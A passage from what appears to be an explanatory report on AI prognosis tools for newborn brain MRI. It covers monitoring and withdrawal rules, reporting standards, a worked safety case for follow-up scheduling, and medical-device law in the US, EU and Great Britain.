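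Of the 1,357 AI devices that Abulibdeh and colleagues examined, only three had a registered trial whose main outcome was something patients would notice, such as survival or the ability to function. The researchers found most trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they may have missed trials that began after authorisation. If the true number were ten times higher, about 98% of the devices would still lack such a trial.

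### Monitoring and a rule for withdrawal

A tool that works at first can perform worse after the hospital replaces a scanner coil, updates its image software or starts admitting a different mix of babies. Staff should track the share of infants flagged, the average predicted risk and the share of failed scans every month. After any change to the scanner, they should go back to running the tool without showing clinicians its predictions until they have checked it.

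Accuracy is harder to monitor because each child's outcome is known only two years after the scan and one hospital has few affected children. Suppose a unit follows 150 very preterm infants a year and 28 have cognitive delay. If the tool's true sensitivity is 60%, the observed figure will range by chance from about 42% to 78%, so the unit could easily overlook a fall to 45%. Five years of data would narrow the range to about 52–68%, but by then the tool would have missed many more children. Hospitals that use the same tool therefore need to pool their results.

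The withdrawal rule should name the person who can switch the tool off and set the conditions before anyone has an interest in keeping it. For a follow-up tool, the hospital might suspend it in any of these cases:

- The share flagged stays outside the expected range for two consecutive quarters.
- The pooled 95% interval for sensitivity lies entirely below the agreed minimum.
- Ranking infants by gestational age turns out to work as well.

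Ordinary incident reports won't replace this. All device makers in the United States must report adverse events, but a family whose child is diagnosed late, at age three, is unlikely to connect the late diagnosis with a scan that wasn't flagged. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), Congress has asked the FDA to report whether it needs new powers to oversee how AI devices perform after release, though some stakeholders think its existing powers are enough.

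Abulibdeh and colleagues cite the failure of a sepsis model in adult medicine. The model, in use at more than half of American hospitals, missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all inpatients. Sepsis becomes apparent within days, but a prediction about a newborn's development at age two can't be checked until then, so a similar failure could go unnoticed for much longer.

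### What the reporting standards demand

Four standards cover different parts of this process: TRIPOD+AI (Collins and colleagues, 2024), PROBAST+AI (Moons and colleagues, 2025), DECIDE-AI (Vasey and colleagues, 2022) and CONSORT-AI (Liu and colleagues, 2020).

| Standard | Use | Main demands | A question for a newborn MRI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Reporting how researchers built or tested a prediction model | Sources of data, outcome definition, sample size, missing data, fairness, full performance results and access to the model | How many infants had no Bayley-III score, and why? |
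| PROBAST+AI | Judging the quality of such a study and its risk of bias | Suitable participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis, and relevance to the intended setting | Did the examiners know the scan results? |
| DECIDE-AI | Reporting early use with clinicians on live cases | Users and their training, how they used the advice, changes to the tool, errors and harms | How often did doctors overrule the tool, and were they right? |
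| CONSORT-AI | Reporting a randomised trial of an AI intervention | The exact version, how staff handled inputs and poor-quality data, how the output affected decisions, and an analysis of errors | What happened to infants whose scans the tool couldn't read? |

PROBAST+AI, an update of the tool that Meijer and colleagues used, is the only one of the four designed for judging a study. The other three are reporting checklists, and a paper can satisfy every item while describing a model that nobody should use. They still help hospitals, because many of the doubts about SwiFT come from missing details. A paper that followed TRIPOD+AI would have to give the number of infants in each analysis and enough information to reconstruct how the results were obtained.

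None of the standards sets a minimum AUC or an acceptable number of missed children. Both depend on how the model is used, so a hospital has to justify the values it chooses.

### A safety case for prioritising follow-up

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. Its main claim is divided into smaller claims, each with supporting evidence. A good safety case also describes what evidence would defeat the claims. In England, the health service's standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 require both the manufacturer of health software and the organisation that deploys it to produce clinical safety cases.

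For a tool that only sets the order of appointments, the main claim would be that using it does not delay any infant's developmental check beyond the clinic's normal limit.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every infant keeps a standard appointment | Booking rules and a monthly audit | The clinic cancels appointments for unflagged infants when it is short of staff |
| The tool ranks infants usefully at this hospital | External validation and local silent running | It does no better than ranking by gestational age |
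| No group waits much longer because of errors | Sensitivity and waiting times by language, sex and gestational age | Delayed children in one group are often last in the queue |
| Staff and parents understand what a flag means | The clinician study and interviews with parents | Letters describe flagged infants as delayed |
| Staff would notice a failure | The monitoring plan and a test of the off switch | A scanner update goes live without a check |

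To estimate the possible harm, suppose a clinic has 100 infants to see at ten a week. Ten will later be delayed, and the tool flags 24 infants, including six of those ten. If the clinic sees the flagged infants first, they wait an average of 3.8 weeks less than they would in a random order. The other 76, including the four the tool missed who will later be delayed, wait an average of 1.2 weeks longer.

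A delay of 1.2 weeks is probably acceptable for a developmental check in the first two years. The argument would fail if the clinic had places for only 24 infants, because the four missed children would have no appointment. The same network, with the same error rate, could therefore be safe in one clinic and unsafe in another. The hospital would also have to show that seeing children 3.8 weeks sooner benefits them, since a safe tool may still not be worth its cost.

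### Device law in December 2026

In the United States, software that reads a newborn's MRI to predict development is a medical device, even if a doctor makes the final decision. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016, but not software meant to "acquire, process or analyze a medical image", as the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption on 6 January 2026, but it could not remove the image restriction through guidance because the restriction is in the statute. The law firm Covington concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the revision did not fundamentally loosen regulation.

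A model that used only medical records, like Bowe and colleagues', might qualify for the exemption if doctors could independently review the basis for its advice. The law could therefore make it easier to market a model that doesn't use scans, which is another reason to test whether scans improve predictions.

The FDA sorts devices into three risk classes, and most AI devices fall in the middle one. Their makers usually follow the 510(k) route by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Of 1,614 AI authorisations up to June 2026, 96% used this route and 40 used the "de novo" route for new types of low- or moderate-risk device, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. A newborn prognosis tool would probably need the de novo route, because it has no obvious equivalent.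 A tool for decisions about life support could fall into the highest-risk class, which requires clinical evidence and premarket approval.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The follow-up tool might be class IIa, while a tool for life-support decisions would be class III. An independent body has to assess devices in all these classes before they are sold.

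The EU's AI Act treats AI devices that need this independent assessment as high-risk. The Act's requirements for these devices include risk management, suitable training data, record-keeping and human oversight. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these requirements to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, 2026). The device regulation still applies to a tool for newborn brain scans in the meantime.

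Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, as amended, while Northern Ireland follows EU device rules. The British regulations derive from older EU directives, under which much stand-alone software fell into the lowest risk class. The regulator plans to move such software into higher classes. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to collect and report evidence on devices in use.

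Few authorised AI devices are meant for children. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined 952 American entries up to November 2024. Only 42 (4.4%) had a label that specified ages between 0 and 17, and five different devices were exclusively for children. Another 102 had general labels such as "all ages", and 565 did not mention age.

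A different study counted 149 of 876 devices as labelled for children, according to *Only 20% of AI devices for children used pediatric data to train* in Becker's Hospital Review. Adding the "all ages" devices to the 42 gives 144, so the two counts are close. Only 19% of the 149 reported using children's data in development. A label that includes children is therefore weak evidence that a device works for them, and weaker still for newborns, whose brains look so different on MRI.

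No newborn MRI prognosis tool appears to be among the authorised devices. The evidence is indirect and comes from the small number of paediatric devices and the developers' own statements. AI-OPiNE, for example, remains a research model.
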